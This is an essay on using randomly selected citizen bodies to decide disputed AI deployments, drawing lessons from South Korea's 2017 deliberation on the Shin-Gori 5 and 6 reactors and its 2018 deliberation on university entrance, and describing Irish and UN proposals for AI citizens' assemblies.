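# Using citizen deliberation to decide disputed AI deployments: lessons from nuclear power

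## How randomly selected citizen bodies work, and why AI disputes are being put to them

A mini-public is a group of people, chosen at random from the population, who study a disputed public question, discuss it and report a judgment. Governments have used mini-publics since the 1970s, on matters from town planning to abortion, and some politicians and campaigners now want to use them for artificial intelligence. Suppose a country is split over an AI deployment, meaning the use of an AI system in a real setting where it affects people, such as police cameras that recognise faces or software that decides who gets a loan. Can a few dozen or a few hundred people picked by lottery reach an answer that the losing side will accept?

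The method has a track record outside AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method, calls all of them citizens' assemblies, but notes that they are also called juries, panels or councils, depending on size and country. Researchers more often use "mini-public" for all of them and keep "citizens' assembly" for the larger bodies that meet over several weekends.

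### The shared procedure

Most mini-publics follow the same steps. The sponsor (the government, company or institute that commissions and pays for the exercise) chooses a question. Organisers invite a large random selection of residents, often thousands. From those who accept, they draw a stratified random sample, a final group that matches set proportions by age, sex, region and sometimes opinion. The participants receive briefing material that makes the case for each option. They discuss it in small groups with a trained moderator, agree on questions, and put them to experts who disagree with one another. This cycle may repeat several times. Then the participants vote, write recommendations or fill in a survey, and the sponsor receives the result.

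James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy, explained the reasoning behind these steps in *Why deliberative polling?*, published in the Korea JoongAng Daily in 2017 as South Korea prepared to consult its citizens about two half-built reactors. Open meetings and online forums attract lobbyists and people who already feel strongly. An ordinary poll of a random sample avoids that problem but mostly records impressions of headlines, because people with one vote among millions have little reason to study the arguments about a power plant. Fishkin calls this being "rationally ignorant". Some respondents even give opinions they don't have. Many Americans, for example, told pollsters what they thought of the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that never existed. People have much more reason to think about an issue when they discuss it with a dozen others and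 are given time and a briefing.

Fishkin insists that an advisory group vet the briefing for balance and accuracy, and that moderators keep the discussion civil without supplying information of their own. Experts make no speeches and answer only the questions the small groups have chosen, so the participants decide what the sessions are about.

### Three forms

The forms differ mainly in how many people take part, how long they meet and what they hand over at the end.

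| Form | Participants | Usual length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | A few hundred | A weekend | Survey of opinions before and after briefing and discussion, with no attempt to reach agreement |
| Citizens' jury | Usually 12 to 50 | A few days | Written recommendations, after hearing witnesses |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 40 to 150 | Several weekends, often over some months | Recommendations on which the members vote |

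The American political scientist Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the early 1970s, borrowing the small panel and witnesses from the courtroom. The sociologist Peter Dienel independently developed the planning cell in West Germany at about the same time. In each cell, around 25 people take several days off work to study a local problem while other cells study the same problem in parallel, and the organisers combine the findings in one report. Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 and ran the first in Britain in 1994. By his count, there had been 107 in 27 countries by 2017.

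The size of a citizen body affects what its result can show. For a simple random sample of *n* people who divide about evenly on a question, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 4 percentage points for 500 people, 10 points for 100 and 20 points for 25. A deliberative poll can therefore support a claim about what a population would think if it had the same chance to learn and talk, provided that the people who turn up resemble those who stayed at home. Fishkin tests this by asking a much larger sample the same questions at the outset and looking for differences between it and the group that deliberates. A jury that divides 15 to 10 cannot support such a claim, and is useful instead for the reasons it gives.

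An advantage of small bodies, though, is that their members can write new options, while survey respondents choose among options that somebody else wrote. A citizens' jury or assembly could propose, for instance, that a hospital may use a diagnostic system so long as a doctor signs each result and the hospital publishes its errors. This matters for AI because many disputes are more about conditions like these than about whether to allow a system at all.

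### What the result counts for

A mini-public's judgment may be advisory, politically promised or legally binding, and a great deal of confusion comes from running these together.

Ireland's citizens' assemblies are advisory, so nobody is obliged to follow their recommendations. The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use finished meeting in October 2023 and sent its report to parliament that December. In the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Questions 8–15* (2024), the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, explained that the two houses would now refer the report on. Politicians would decide what to do with the recommendations.

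A result is politically promised when whoever has the power to decide says beforehand that they will follow it. South Korea's government made this promise in 2017, and the participants then recommended finishing the reactors. Decision-makers who break such a promise risk only embarrassment and losing votes at the next election, though both can be strong deterrents.

A legally binding decision is one that officials must by law carry out. Trial juries can make such decisions, but mini-publics on policy have almost never been able to, because constitutions generally reserve lawmaking to elected bodies or to the voters as a whole. The government of the Canadian province of British Columbia went part of the way by promising a referendum on whatever voting system a citizens' assembly proposed in 2004. In 2005 almost 58 per cent of voters backed the proposal, short of the 60 per cent that the government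 had required, so the old system stayed.

How much power a process has is separate from how well it works. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework called Democracy Levels for judging AI companies and regulators, which scores the degree to which democratic processes make the decisions separately from the quality of those processes. The distinction matters because a badly briefed group would do more damage if its verdict were binding than a good group would if its advice were ignored.

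Surveys suggest the public would go further than governments have. DemocracyNext cites a 2021 Sciences Po survey in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, in which between 55 and 71 per cent thought governments should be obliged to implement what citizens' assemblies recommend. Fishkin's complaint about polls applies here too. Few of those respondents can have seen an assembly at work, and some may have answered much like the Americans who gave opinions on the fictitious Public Affairs Act.

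### Why anyone should accept the verdict

A decision is legitimate when people who disagree with it have a reason to accept it. Someone on the losing side of a mini-public might look for that reason in who took part, how fair the process was, or how good the result is. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems well. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy for the process in between.

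A citizen body can have a representative sample, a fair process or a sound recommendation without having the other two. Organisers may draw a representative sample and then give it a briefing slanted by a sponsor. They may run fair discussions among people who agreed to come because the subject already interested them. A fair process with the right people can still produce a recommendation that is unworkable or rests on a technical mistake. Someone on the losing side may also accept that all three conditions were met and still object that nobody elected the participants. That objection grows stronger as the result moves from advice towards binding law.

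The three also compete for time and money. More participants make a better sample, but each then gets less time with the experts. A longer programme leads to better-informed judgments, but it drives away people who have small children or work shifts.

### The question in 2026

Citizens in several countries have already deliberated about AI, and demand for more is growing. In Ireland, the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of members of both houses of parliament, has called twice for a citizens' assembly. The first call came in December 2025, after hearings that ran from June to November. RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI* reported it as one of 85 recommendations. The proposed subject is "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology", and SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim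 Report* (2025) summarised the purpose as public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics. This remit is very wide and includes no particular deployment for participants to allow or refuse.

When the Dáil, the lower house, debated that report in February 2026, Deputy Sinéad Gibney called the committee the most divisive of the three she sat on, with government members stressing enterprise and competitiveness and the opposition stressing trust and risk. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan of the governing party Fine Gael, rejected that description as unfair (Oireachtas, 2026). Yet the call for an assembly had support from both camps. Darren O'Rourke of the opposition party Sinn Féin wanted to take the discussion beyond "the echo chambers of experts", and Geoghegan pressed for an assembly in June, when the committee repeated its recommendation in a second interim report.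 He argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI will change every sector of the economy and that earlier assemblies had built consensus on hard national issues. It probably helps that an assembly commits neither camp to a policy.

The committee cannot convene a citizens' assembly itself because both houses must pass resolutions to establish one, as the Taoiseach explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). Assemblies then work independently of the government. In October 2026 the Taoiseach was preparing a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). The parliamentary committee was meanwhile finishing a third interim report, which some members had allegedly tried to weaken (Brennan, *Oireachtas committee members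 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'*, 2026).

A coalition of charities, universities and research institutes is campaigning for a citizens' track, a standing channel that would carry the results of public deliberation into talks between governments about AI. The advocacy group Connected by Data is interim secretariat for the campaign, Citizens' Track on AI. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the model is a citizens' track on climate that began at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference. The campaign began in March 2026 with an online workshop that the Swiss foreign ministry helped to run, described in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Connected by Data then put the idea to the United Nations in its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*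 (2026).

The coalition published its white paper on 6 July, the opening day of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The two-day meeting in Geneva drew more than 2,000 people (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026, *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*). Davies's summary of the paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks leaders to create "docking points", places in the official process where they would hear and respond to citizens' conclusions. The track would be advisory. Davies argues that without it the deployment and governance of AI "will lack legitimacy and risk public backlash", and says there is clear evidence that participation works in technical, high-stakes global negotiations. That is a strong claim, since the climate track that serves as the model is only about a year old.

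The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that the campaign's evidence base is a case book of more than 80 public exercises on AI over five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries. That averages about 2,500 people per exercise, several times the size of even a large deliberative poll, so most of the participants must have taken part in something other than a mini-public.

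### Why nuclear power is a useful comparison

Nuclear power raised similar problems for public decisions decades before AI did. The risks are too technical for ordinary people to check for themselves, and qualified experts disagree publicly about the chance of a serious accident or the safety of stored waste. Utilities, construction firms, unions, host towns and environmental groups all have a great deal at stake, and each can pay for or recruit its own experts. There are also questions that engineers cannot answer, such as how much accident risk is worth taking for cheaper or cleaner electricity, and what people alive now owe to those who will inherit the waste. Fishkin asked of the Korean reactors whose values the technocrats would use if they decided alone. The same question applies to officials who must decide whether an AI system's faster decisions justify wrongly turning some people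 down.

The comparison between AI and nuclear power has limits. A reactor stays in one place and its design changes slowly, while a company may replace an AI model between an assembly's first weekend and its last. States license each reactor and can stop it, but many AI systems go into use without such permission, so the power to act on an assembly's verdict may lie with a company that never agreed to consider it. Getting the facts can also be hard. In the Dáil debate, the responsible minister regretted that Microsoft and OpenAI had not attended a hearing of the AI committee that week, and that the social media company X had not replied at all. A group of citizens picked by lottery would have less influence over these companies than a committee of parliament.

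## The Korean deliberation on two reactors, 2017

The South Korean state owned the company building the reactors Shin-Gori 5 and 6, so the government could stop the work, ask the public and keep its promise to act on either answer. Few mini-publics have had such high stakes. The organisers published their survey data, so researchers can check the official account.

### Moon's pledge and the money already spent

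Moon Jae-in won the May 2017 presidential election after promising to phase out coal and nuclear power and to cancel Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The country's 24 reactors supplied about a third of its electricity, as Se Young Jang explained in The Diplomat (2017), but many people had begun to doubt that they were safe. In 2016 the strongest earthquake ever recorded in South Korea had struck less than 50 kilometres from the Shin-Gori plant. Almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the plant, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima. Even the conservative candidate, Hong Joon-pyo, who favoured nuclear power, said during the campaign that the country should avoid building new plants, according to *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (Joo, Lee and Park, 2019), a Hanyang University review of how South Korea runs public deliberations.

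By the end of May the two reactors were 28.8 per cent complete overall, but only 10.4 per cent of the building work was done. Jang put the money already spent at about $1.4 billion and the total loss from cancelling at $2.3 billion. Residents of the district around the plant had begun to organise against cancellation, arguing that they had invited the reactors to bring jobs and development.

On 19 June Moon spoke at the closing ceremony for Kori 1, the country's oldest commercial reactor. He did not cancel Shin-Gori 5 and 6, but said the government would seek a "social consensus" on them and follow it, taking into account safety, construction progress, costs and the country's reserve generating capacity. Joo and colleagues point out that neither side had asked for a public deliberation and that the government consulted neither before announcing one. Anti-nuclear campaigners, who had expected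 Moon to keep his pledge, argued among themselves about whether to take part. Supporters of the reactors were also unhappy, because construction was now in doubt.

The cabinet approved the plan on 27 June. On 14 July the board of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned operator, voted to suspend construction for three months. The company expected this to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. The cost of nearly 8 billion won a week gave the organisers a strong reason to finish on time. Critics said that stopping work before the deliberation showed that the government had prejudged the answer.

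### The Committee and its mandate

The prime minister set up the Public Deliberation Committee by directive on 17 July, and it began work a week later. Academic institutions nominated 17 candidates from four fields: the humanities and social sciences, science and technology, surveys and statistics, and conflict management. The government appointed nine of them, with Kim Ji-hyung as chair. These details, and many of those below, come from Participedia, an online archive of public participation exercises, whose account relies heavily on the Committee's own report.

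The Committee's job was to design and run the process and turn the participants' answers into a recommendation to the government. Its members did not decide the fate of the reactors. Under the directive, the Committee ceased to exist on the day it announced the result, so no member would be in office to defend or carry out the recommendation.

The Committee adapted Fishkin's deliberative poll and called the result a "participatory survey". In its white paper, which Joo and colleagues quote at length, it explained that an ordinary format would not do because the question allowed only two answers, construction was already well under way, and a presidential pledge had made the issue highly political. The head of the deliberation centre at Hankook Research, the polling company that ran the surveys, said the new name also avoided having to pay Fishkin and his centre a fee and involve them in the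 work.

The Committee deliberately departed from the usual format by emphasizing communication with the rest of the public. It opened a website on 10 August, held debates around the country and arranged televised debates between academics. By early December, the public had left 8,765 posts on the website's suggestion board. The Committee said it read the posts but would not answer them individually. An official verification committee later concluded that most of this communication was one-way publicity.

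### From a telephone survey to a weekend in Cheonan

The Committee surveyed opinion in four waves. In the first, interviewers telephoned 20,006 adults across the country and asked, among other things, whether they would take part in the deliberation. From the 5,981 who said yes, the Committee drew 500 people to match the respondents by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. One participant wrote in Hankyoreh's *나는 신고리 5·6호기 공론조사 시민참여단입니다* ("I am a participant in the Shin-Gori 5 and 6 deliberative poll") that they had assumed the call was just another opinion poll, agreed out of curiosity, and learned about a week later that they had been selected.

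The participants' programme ran for 33 days from 13 September. Of the 500 participants, 478 came to an orientation on 16 September, and the Committee held the second wave of its survey around that event. To set a baseline before the learning began, it asked participants about their knowledge of nuclear power, the values they thought were at stake and the sources they trusted. Unlike in the first wave, it did not ask whether to finish the reactors.

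The main text was a 70-page sourcebook in four chapters. The Committee wrote one chapter on the deliberation and another on nuclear power and its history in Korea, and each side wrote one making its case. Half the copies, chosen at random, had the two sides' chapters in reverse order, so that neither side always came first. Experts appointed by the Committee checked the numerical claims but not the rest of the arguments.

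The Committee had meant to hand out the sourcebook at the orientation, but the two sides quarrelled over its contents and participants did not get it until 28 September. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which backed the reactors, was still protesting that day about errors in the opposing chapter. The delay cut the reading time from about four weeks to two, and those two weeks included a national holiday. Even so, 65.9 per cent of participants told the Committee they had read the whole book, and another 16.3 per cent said they had read more than half.

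Between 21 September and 7 October the Committee also released 11 online lectures. One explained the process, and the other ten came in pairs, one from each side, covering safety, electricity supply, the effect on industry, the outlook for energy policy and closing arguments. Participants viewed 92 per cent of the lectures, and throughout the period they could ask experts from both sides questions online.

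### How the forum worked

On Friday 13 October, 471 participants arrived at a residential centre in Cheonan, south of Seoul, for a forum lasting three days and two nights. They filled in the third wave on arrival. The forum had four sessions:

1. The general case for stopping or resuming construction.
2. Safety and the environment.
3. The economic consequences.
4. Final deliberation and how society could accept the outcome.

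Each session began with presentations from both sides. The participants then split into groups of nine or ten for 60 minutes. Moderators were supposed to let the groups run their own discussion. Every group had to agree on one question for the side that wanted to resume and one for the side that wanted to stop. Back in the hall, a speaker from the side being questioned had two minutes to answer, the other side had two minutes to rebut, and the first speaker had one minute to reply.

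These rules gave the two sides equal time but left little time for the participants. With about 50 groups of nine or ten people, each asking two questions, every session would have produced about 100 questions, of which the speakers answered 20. At up to five minutes each, those 20 could take an hour and forty minutes. In the small groups, an even share of the hour would have given each person about six minutes to speak, but Joo and colleagues cite an estimate that the average was less than two in the discussions of particular issues.

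After the last session the participants completed the fourth survey wave, which determined the result. The Committee first let them answer that they were undecided. It then made them choose between resuming and stopping construction, because it worried that the result would otherwise be too close to call.

### The verdict on the reactors

Kim Ji-hyung announced on 20 October that 59.5 per cent of the 471 participants favoured resuming construction and 40.5 per cent favoured stopping it. English-language reports often called the participants a jury, as *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) did. But the group was far too large for a citizens' jury, and its members answered a survey individually without trying to reach a joint decision.

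The Committee had said beforehand that it would recommend the majority's choice only if the gap between the two sides exceeded the sampling error. Kim Ji-hyung's statement, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (2017), gave the margin of error as plus or minus 3.6 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula for a simple random sample of 471 people gives 4.5 points. The Committee's figure is lower because it allowed for how opinion varied by sex and age, and matching a sample to the population on such traits reduces sampling error.

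Kim compared the 19-point gap directly with the 3.6-point margin of error, which slightly overstates the strength of the result. The two shares must add up to 100, so every point one gains the other loses, and the error on the gap is twice the error on either share. The gap therefore had to exceed about 7 points, or 9 by the simple formula, and it easily did. Kim added that resuming construction had also led in the first wave and that its lead had grown with each wave. The margin of error does not account for any difference between the people who volunteered and those who did not.

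### Why the published figure differs from the head count

The published percentages do not match the raw counts. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) reports 275 participants for resuming and 196 for stopping, or 58.4 per cent to 41.6. *신고리 원전 공론조사 데이터 분석을 통한 기술 시민권 탐색* (Kim Ji-yeon, Kim Myeong-sim and colleagues, 2018), a study of the Committee's released data, gives the same totals and also reports the answers people gave when "undecided" was still an option.

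| Count | Resume | Stop | Undecided or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, undecided allowed | 265 (56.3%) | 191 (40.6%) | 15 (3.2%) |
| Participants, forced to choose | 275 (58.4%) | 196 (41.6%) | Not offered |
| Published result, forced to choose | 59.5% | 40.5% | Not offered |

Support for resuming construction rose from 56.3 to 58.4 per cent when participants had to choose a side, which added ten people to those in favour and five to those against. The remaining 1.1 points probably come from weighting, which means counting some answers slightly more than others so that the group matches the population it represents. This is an inference, because Kim Ji-hyung gave no weighting formula when he announced the result, but the data are consistent with it. In the first wave, 27.6 per cent of the 20,006 respondents wanted to stop construction. Among the 471 people who finished the programme,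 29.1 per cent had initially held that view, so opponents of the reactors were slightly over-represented. Restoring the first-wave proportions raises support for resuming by about 0.4 points. Corrections for age and sex could account for the rest.

Kim Ji-yeon and colleagues think the figures with an undecided option are the more natural conclusion, because a forced choice makes undecided people pretend to have decided. That is a reasonable objection, but resuming construction led either way, by 74 people when the Committee allowed participants to be undecided and by 79 when it did not.

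### The vote for less nuclear power

The Committee also asked what the country should do about nuclear power in the long run, and 53.2 per cent wanted to reduce it, 35.5 per cent to keep it at its current level and 9.7 per cent to expand it. The government, which considered the phase-out settled, had not planned to ask this question. But the nuclear industry and the Korean Nuclear Society defended the two reactors by arguing that the country should maintain or expand nuclear power, and Kim Ji-hyung said the Committee could no longer avoid the wider issue.

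Many readers abroad heard only about the reactors. Aju Daily, a Korean news service, reported the outcome in English as a blow to Moon's "nuclear-exit" policy. Japanese media presented it as the public's rejection of the phase-out, according to Isozaki's *韓国におけるエネルギー政策転換と「民意」* (2018), a study of public opinion and the change in Korean energy policy. Other outlets reported both results, including Power Magazine in *Citizens’ Jury Recommends Resuming Nuclear Construction in South Korea* (2017).

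Isozaki thinks that the participants wanted less nuclear power but judged that renewable energy could not yet replace it, and so chose to finish what was already under construction. There is nothing contradictory about that position, since a country can open two new reactors while it retires old ones. The trouble is that few participants held it. Kim Ji-yeon and colleagues report how people on each side of the reactor question answered the one about long-term policy, and their percentages convert into these approximate numbers:

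| | Reduce nuclear power | Keep the current level | Expand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 79 | 140 | 45 |
| Stop construction | 170 | 20 | 0 |

The Committee recommended finishing the reactors and reducing nuclear power. Each recommendation had majority support, but only 79 participants, about one in six, supported both. The majority for reducing nuclear power came mainly from people who had voted against finishing the reactors, and the 79 made up roughly a third of it.

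Isozaki's explanation fits the 79. When asked why they wanted to resume construction, 33 cited the stability of the electricity supply and 22 cited harm to jobs and exports. Only eight chose the loss of money already committed (2.8 trillion won, according to the survey). The Committee never asked them why they wanted to reduce nuclear power, so any account of those reasons is a guess.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose an assembly voted to let one hospital use a diagnostic system and then voted for less automation in medicine generally. Officials would need to know how many members had voted for both before saying that the assembly wanted both.

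### What the participants asked for

The Committee wanted the losing side to get something from the outcome. It therefore asked every participant what measures should accompany a decision to resume, from the point of view of those who wanted to stop, and what measures should accompany a decision to stop, from the point of view of those who wanted to resume. Participants could choose from a list and also write in their own ideas. Kim and Yim found that 399 of the 471 wrote something in answer to at least one question.

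Asked what should be done if construction resumed, 33.0 per cent chose stricter safety standards, 27.6 per cent more investment in renewable energy and 25.3 per cent a prompt solution for spent fuel. In their own words, 74 people asked for action against corruption and more openness in running nuclear plants, and 59 asked for measures to protect or compensate people living nearby.

Kim and Yim were surprised by how many participants' written suggestions mentioned local residents. The topic had hardly come up in the sourcebook, the lectures or the debates; they found only one sentence on it, lasting about five seconds, in an online lecture. But a speaker for the side that wanted to stop construction had talked about residents' suffering in a presentation just before the final survey. Kim and Yim conclude that participants were swayed by what they had heard last, and that organisers should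 design against this. The timing is suggestive, though people who had spent a month reading about reactors in a crowded region could have thought of the neighbours unprompted. Their evidence concerns the written suggestions, and they do not show that the presentation changed the vote on the reactors.

### The reasons they gave, and their complaints

In the final survey the participants rated six considerations from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). Safety had the highest average at 6.7, followed by a stable energy supply at 6.33 and the environment at 6.29. Since almost everything scored highly, the differences between the camps are more informative than the overall order. People who voted to stop rated safety at 6.85 and a stable supply at 5.84. Those who voted to resume rated both at about 6.6, so they cared almost as much about safety as their opponents did but didn't put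 it ahead of a reliable supply. They also rated the economics of generating electricity much higher than their opponents did, at 6.37 against 5.42.

The participants found the material informative and the event well organised. A majority said the process had encouraged civic participation and shown them the value of public deliberation. The participant who wrote for Hankyoreh described people in the hall as sincere and open-minded, and wrote the article partly because a critical news report seemed to give only part of the truth.

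Participants complained mainly about too little discussion. Many said that an hour was too short for a group of nine or ten and that much of it went on wording the group's questions. One participant told Joo and colleagues that the forum should have lasted five days and that some people had not managed to absorb the material. Participants were also frustrated with the experts, who contradicted each other on basic facts, such as whether existing plants could meet demand in 2030. By the final question session, participants were so exasperated that the speakers and the chair asked for their patience.

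Joo and colleagues quote a stronger criticism from Oh Hyun-chul, who called the exercise a deliberative poll in appearance only, because the schedule left no time for citizens to debate with one another in depth. The timings support this criticism of the forum, but it is less fair to the month as a whole, since most participants had read the book and watched the lectures before they arrived. They did not get the chance to test what they had learned against the views of people who disagreed.

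### The cabinet's decision

Moon accepted the recommendation on 22 October. Two days later he chaired the cabinet meeting that adopted it, less than four months after the cabinet had approved the exercise. The government published its decision as *신고리 5·6호기 건설 재개 방침과 에너지전환(탈원전) 로드맵 확정* (2017) ("Policy on resuming construction of Shin-Gori 5 and 6 and energy transition roadmap confirmed"). The government justified resuming construction by citing the 19-point gap, its widening as people deliberated, and the fairness of the process. The operator would compensate contractors for their costs during the suspension.

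The cabinet also acted on the participants' requests. It ordered work so that by June 2018 every reactor could withstand a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, and it promised new methods for assessing accidents that strike several reactors on one site at once. It planned to raise renewable energy from 7 to 20 per cent of generation by 2030, a target Moon had already set during his campaign.

On long-term policy the government had much more freedom, because the participants had voted to "reduce" nuclear power without saying how far or how fast. The cabinet followed the phase-out it had already planned. It cancelled six planned reactors, ruled out extending the lives of old ones and said it would close the Wolsong 1 reactor early. Under this roadmap the number of reactors would first rise from 24 to 28 by 2022, as Shin-Gori 5 and 6 and three others opened, and then fall to 14 by 2038.

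## Choosing a question such a body can answer

The cabinet had almost no room to interpret the vote on Shin-Gori 5 and 6, but a great deal when it came to the vote to "reduce" nuclear power. The same 471 people gave both answers in the same survey, so the difference came from the questions. A sponsor has to settle the question before almost anything else, because the length of the programme, the briefing and the final survey all depend on it.

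### Five conditions

South Korea had put a nuclear question to the public before 2017. It had no permanent disposal site for spent fuel, the highly radioactive material left over from running a reactor. The government had failed nine times since 1983 to find a site for nuclear waste, and the one it then secured, in Gyeongju, was for less radioactive material. From October 2013 a committee spent 20 months consulting the public about spent fuel. According to Joo and colleagues, the share of participants who would accept a 10 per cent rise in electricity prices to pay for a solution rose from 32.6 to 61.3 per cent. The committee then proposed opening a disposal facility by 2053, but gave no specifics.

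The 2017 vote on the reactors, by contrast, led to a cabinet decision within four days. Comparing the two exercises suggests five conditions that a question should meet:

1. There is a specific decision to take. "Finish or cancel" applied to two named reactors, so anyone could check whether the government had complied. Nobody can yet check a promise about 2053.
2. One body can carry the decision out. The state owned the company building the reactors, so the government could act on either answer.
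3. There is a deadline. The operator had suspended construction for only three months, and each idle week cost money, so the government could not put the result aside.
4. The options exist. Builders could have gone back to work or left the site the next day, whereas the country had nowhere to put its spent fuel.
5. The dispute is about values as well as facts. Engineers can work out how strong an earthquake a reactor would survive. They have no special authority on how much risk 4 million neighbours should bear for a steadier electricity supply.

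A question that misses one of these may still be worth asking, though the sponsor should then expect advice and not a decision.

### Was it the wrong question?

The narrow question gave the Korean participants only one subject to learn in about a month, and it made the majority's choice clear. It also guaranteed that one side would lose everything. In its own white paper, quoted by Joo and colleagues, the Committee called the choice a zero-sum game and expected it to sharpen the conflict. Participants could not vote to finish one reactor and cancel the other, or to finish both in exchange for closing older ones sooner. The official verification committee later advised organisers to spend at least a year preparing and to offer several scenarios instead of a yes-or-no choice.

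In December 2017, The Dissolve published a more hostile critique by a reporter who supported the phase-out and had long campaigned for public involvement in science policy. The reporter first objected that Moon had promised to cancel the reactors, won the election and then handed the decision to citizens, when a leader in a representative democracy should keep such a pledge. This is a fair criticism of Moon, but candidates make dozens of pledges, so a vote for him was not necessarily a vote against the two reactors.

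The essay also argues that the subject was unsuitable. Citizen panels on technology have usually dealt with new things, such as genetically modified organisms or cloning, in which few people yet have a stake or a fixed opinion. Nuclear power had a whole industry behind it, and Koreans had heard for decades, at school and in the media, that it was the energy of the future. A month of study could hardly undo that. This is a reasonable objection, although 35.8 per cent of the 20,006 people in the first wave were undecided.

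Part of the cost of cancelling after construction had begun could still be avoided. Jang's figures in The Diplomat imply that about $0.9 billion of the loss still lay ahead, and a partly built reactor is cheaper to finish than a new one is to build. Participants who took account of these costs were reasoning correctly. They were not committing the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of money that is gone either way, which the reporter accuses the nuclear industry of exploiting.

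The essay is weakest on the pairing of the two questions. It cites Ko Haksoo of Seoul National University, who warned that asking about the reactors and the phase-out together invited "extremeness aversion", a tendency to avoid the options at either end. Only 79 of the 471 participants chose the compromise of finishing the reactors and reducing nuclear power, though the reporter believed that most had. The pairing may still have influenced some participants, but it cannot explain the two majorities.

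The part of the critique that holds up is mostly about timing. If the government had consulted citizens before construction began, they could have considered more options and would not have had to take half-built reactors into account. The same problem can arise with AI projects if an agency consults the public only after it has signed a contract and retrained its staff.

### A question with too many parts: university entrance, 2018

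The following year the same government asked citizens about university entrance and got no clear answer. Korean universities admit students mainly through either the Suneung, the national entrance exam, or school records, which may mean grades alone or a wider assessment that includes activities outside lessons. Critics of the exam say it reduces teaching to drilling, and critics of the wider assessment say it favours children whose parents can arrange impressive activities for them.

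Lee In-young's 2022 thesis, *대입제도의 공정성 담론 분석* ("An analysis of the discourse on fairness in university entrance"), reconstructs what happened from documents and interviews with 11 people involved. In August 2017 the education ministry proposed absolute grading for the Suneung, which would mark candidates against a fixed standard instead of against each other. After heavy opposition, it postponed the reform for a year. In April 2018 it handed the whole subject to a presidential council on education, which newspapers compared to passing a bomb from hand to hand. The council then appointed a committee to run a public deliberation.

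The committee had to settle three issues at once: how to divide places between the two routes, whether to grade the exam absolutely or relatively, and whether universities could demand minimum exam results from applicants on the school-record route. At a weekend workshop in June, 35 pupils, teachers, parents, campaigners, university staff and admissions experts combined positions on these issues into four options. The group behind option 1 first wanted the exam route to fill half of all places, but chose 45 per cent because it thought that would be easier to win. Several teachers' and education groups jointly backed option 2, and learned only at the end that each could have proposed its own.

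In late July, 490 citizens finished the programme and rated each package separately on a five-point scale. The committee counted the top two ratings as support.

| Option | Places filled through the exam | Exam grading | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 45 per cent | Relative | 52.5% |
| 2 | No figure | Absolute in all subjects | 48.1% |
| 3 | Each university decides, but should not rely on one route | Relative | 37.1% |
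| 4 | More than before, with a balance between the two kinds of school-record admission | Relative | Third, between options 2 and 3 |

The committee could not name a winner because it judged the gap between options 1 and 2 too small to be statistically significant. The voting method made this likely, since participants could support as many packages as they liked. The figures therefore add up to well over 100 per cent, and a few people must have supported both leading options even though one kept relative grading and the other abolished it.

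Voting on packages also obscured what participants wanted. When asked about each issue separately, they leaned towards more exam places and, in the longer run, towards absolute grading in more subjects, but no package combined the two. As with the reactors, the two majorities may have been different people, but anyone who did want both could not vote for that combination.

Joo and colleagues call the exercise a failure and report two criticisms of its design. One is that supporters of relative grading had three times as much opportunity to present their case, because three of the four packages kept it. The other is from Park Tae-soon, who likened the schedule to giving someone one hour to solve five difficult equations when that person needs five hours for each. Kang (2024), in a Hiroshima University thesis on Korean entrance policy, attributes the lack of agreement to clashing interests.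 Those surely contributed, but interests also clashed over the reactors, and a simple choice still produced a majority there.

The council then recommended more exam places without naming a figure. On 17 August the ministry told universities to fill at least 30 per cent of places through the exam, and linked compliance to a funding programme. It also extended absolute grading, but only to second foreign languages and classical Chinese. Universities that already took 30 per cent of their students on school grades were exempt from the exam quota. The man who had proposed option 4 told Lee that this left about 15 universities that mattered and perhaps 5,300 extra exam places, less than 2 per cent of the national intake.

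Even that settlement lasted only 15 months. In 2019 a scandal broke over how the daughter of the justice minister, Cho Kuk, had got into university. Moon called for universities to award more places by exam, and in November the ministry raised the minimum share of such places to 40 per cent at 16 universities in Seoul, without a new deliberation.

Two Korean evaluations of the 2018 exercise are harsh. *2022학년도 대입제도개편 공론화 평가* ("An evaluation of the public deliberation on the 2022 entrance reform") found that participants had gained little from deliberating, that the public hardly accepted the result and that policy barely reflected it. *대입정책 결정 공론화에 대한 체제론적 평가* ("A systems evaluation of the deliberation on entrance policy") found problems of validity and fairness throughout. A near tie does show that the public is divided, but the ministry needed a rule, and it had asked its question in a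 way that could easily fail to produce one.

### How AI decisions differ from reactor decisions

Some AI questions would meet the five conditions as well as the reactors did. Several features of AI make this harder.

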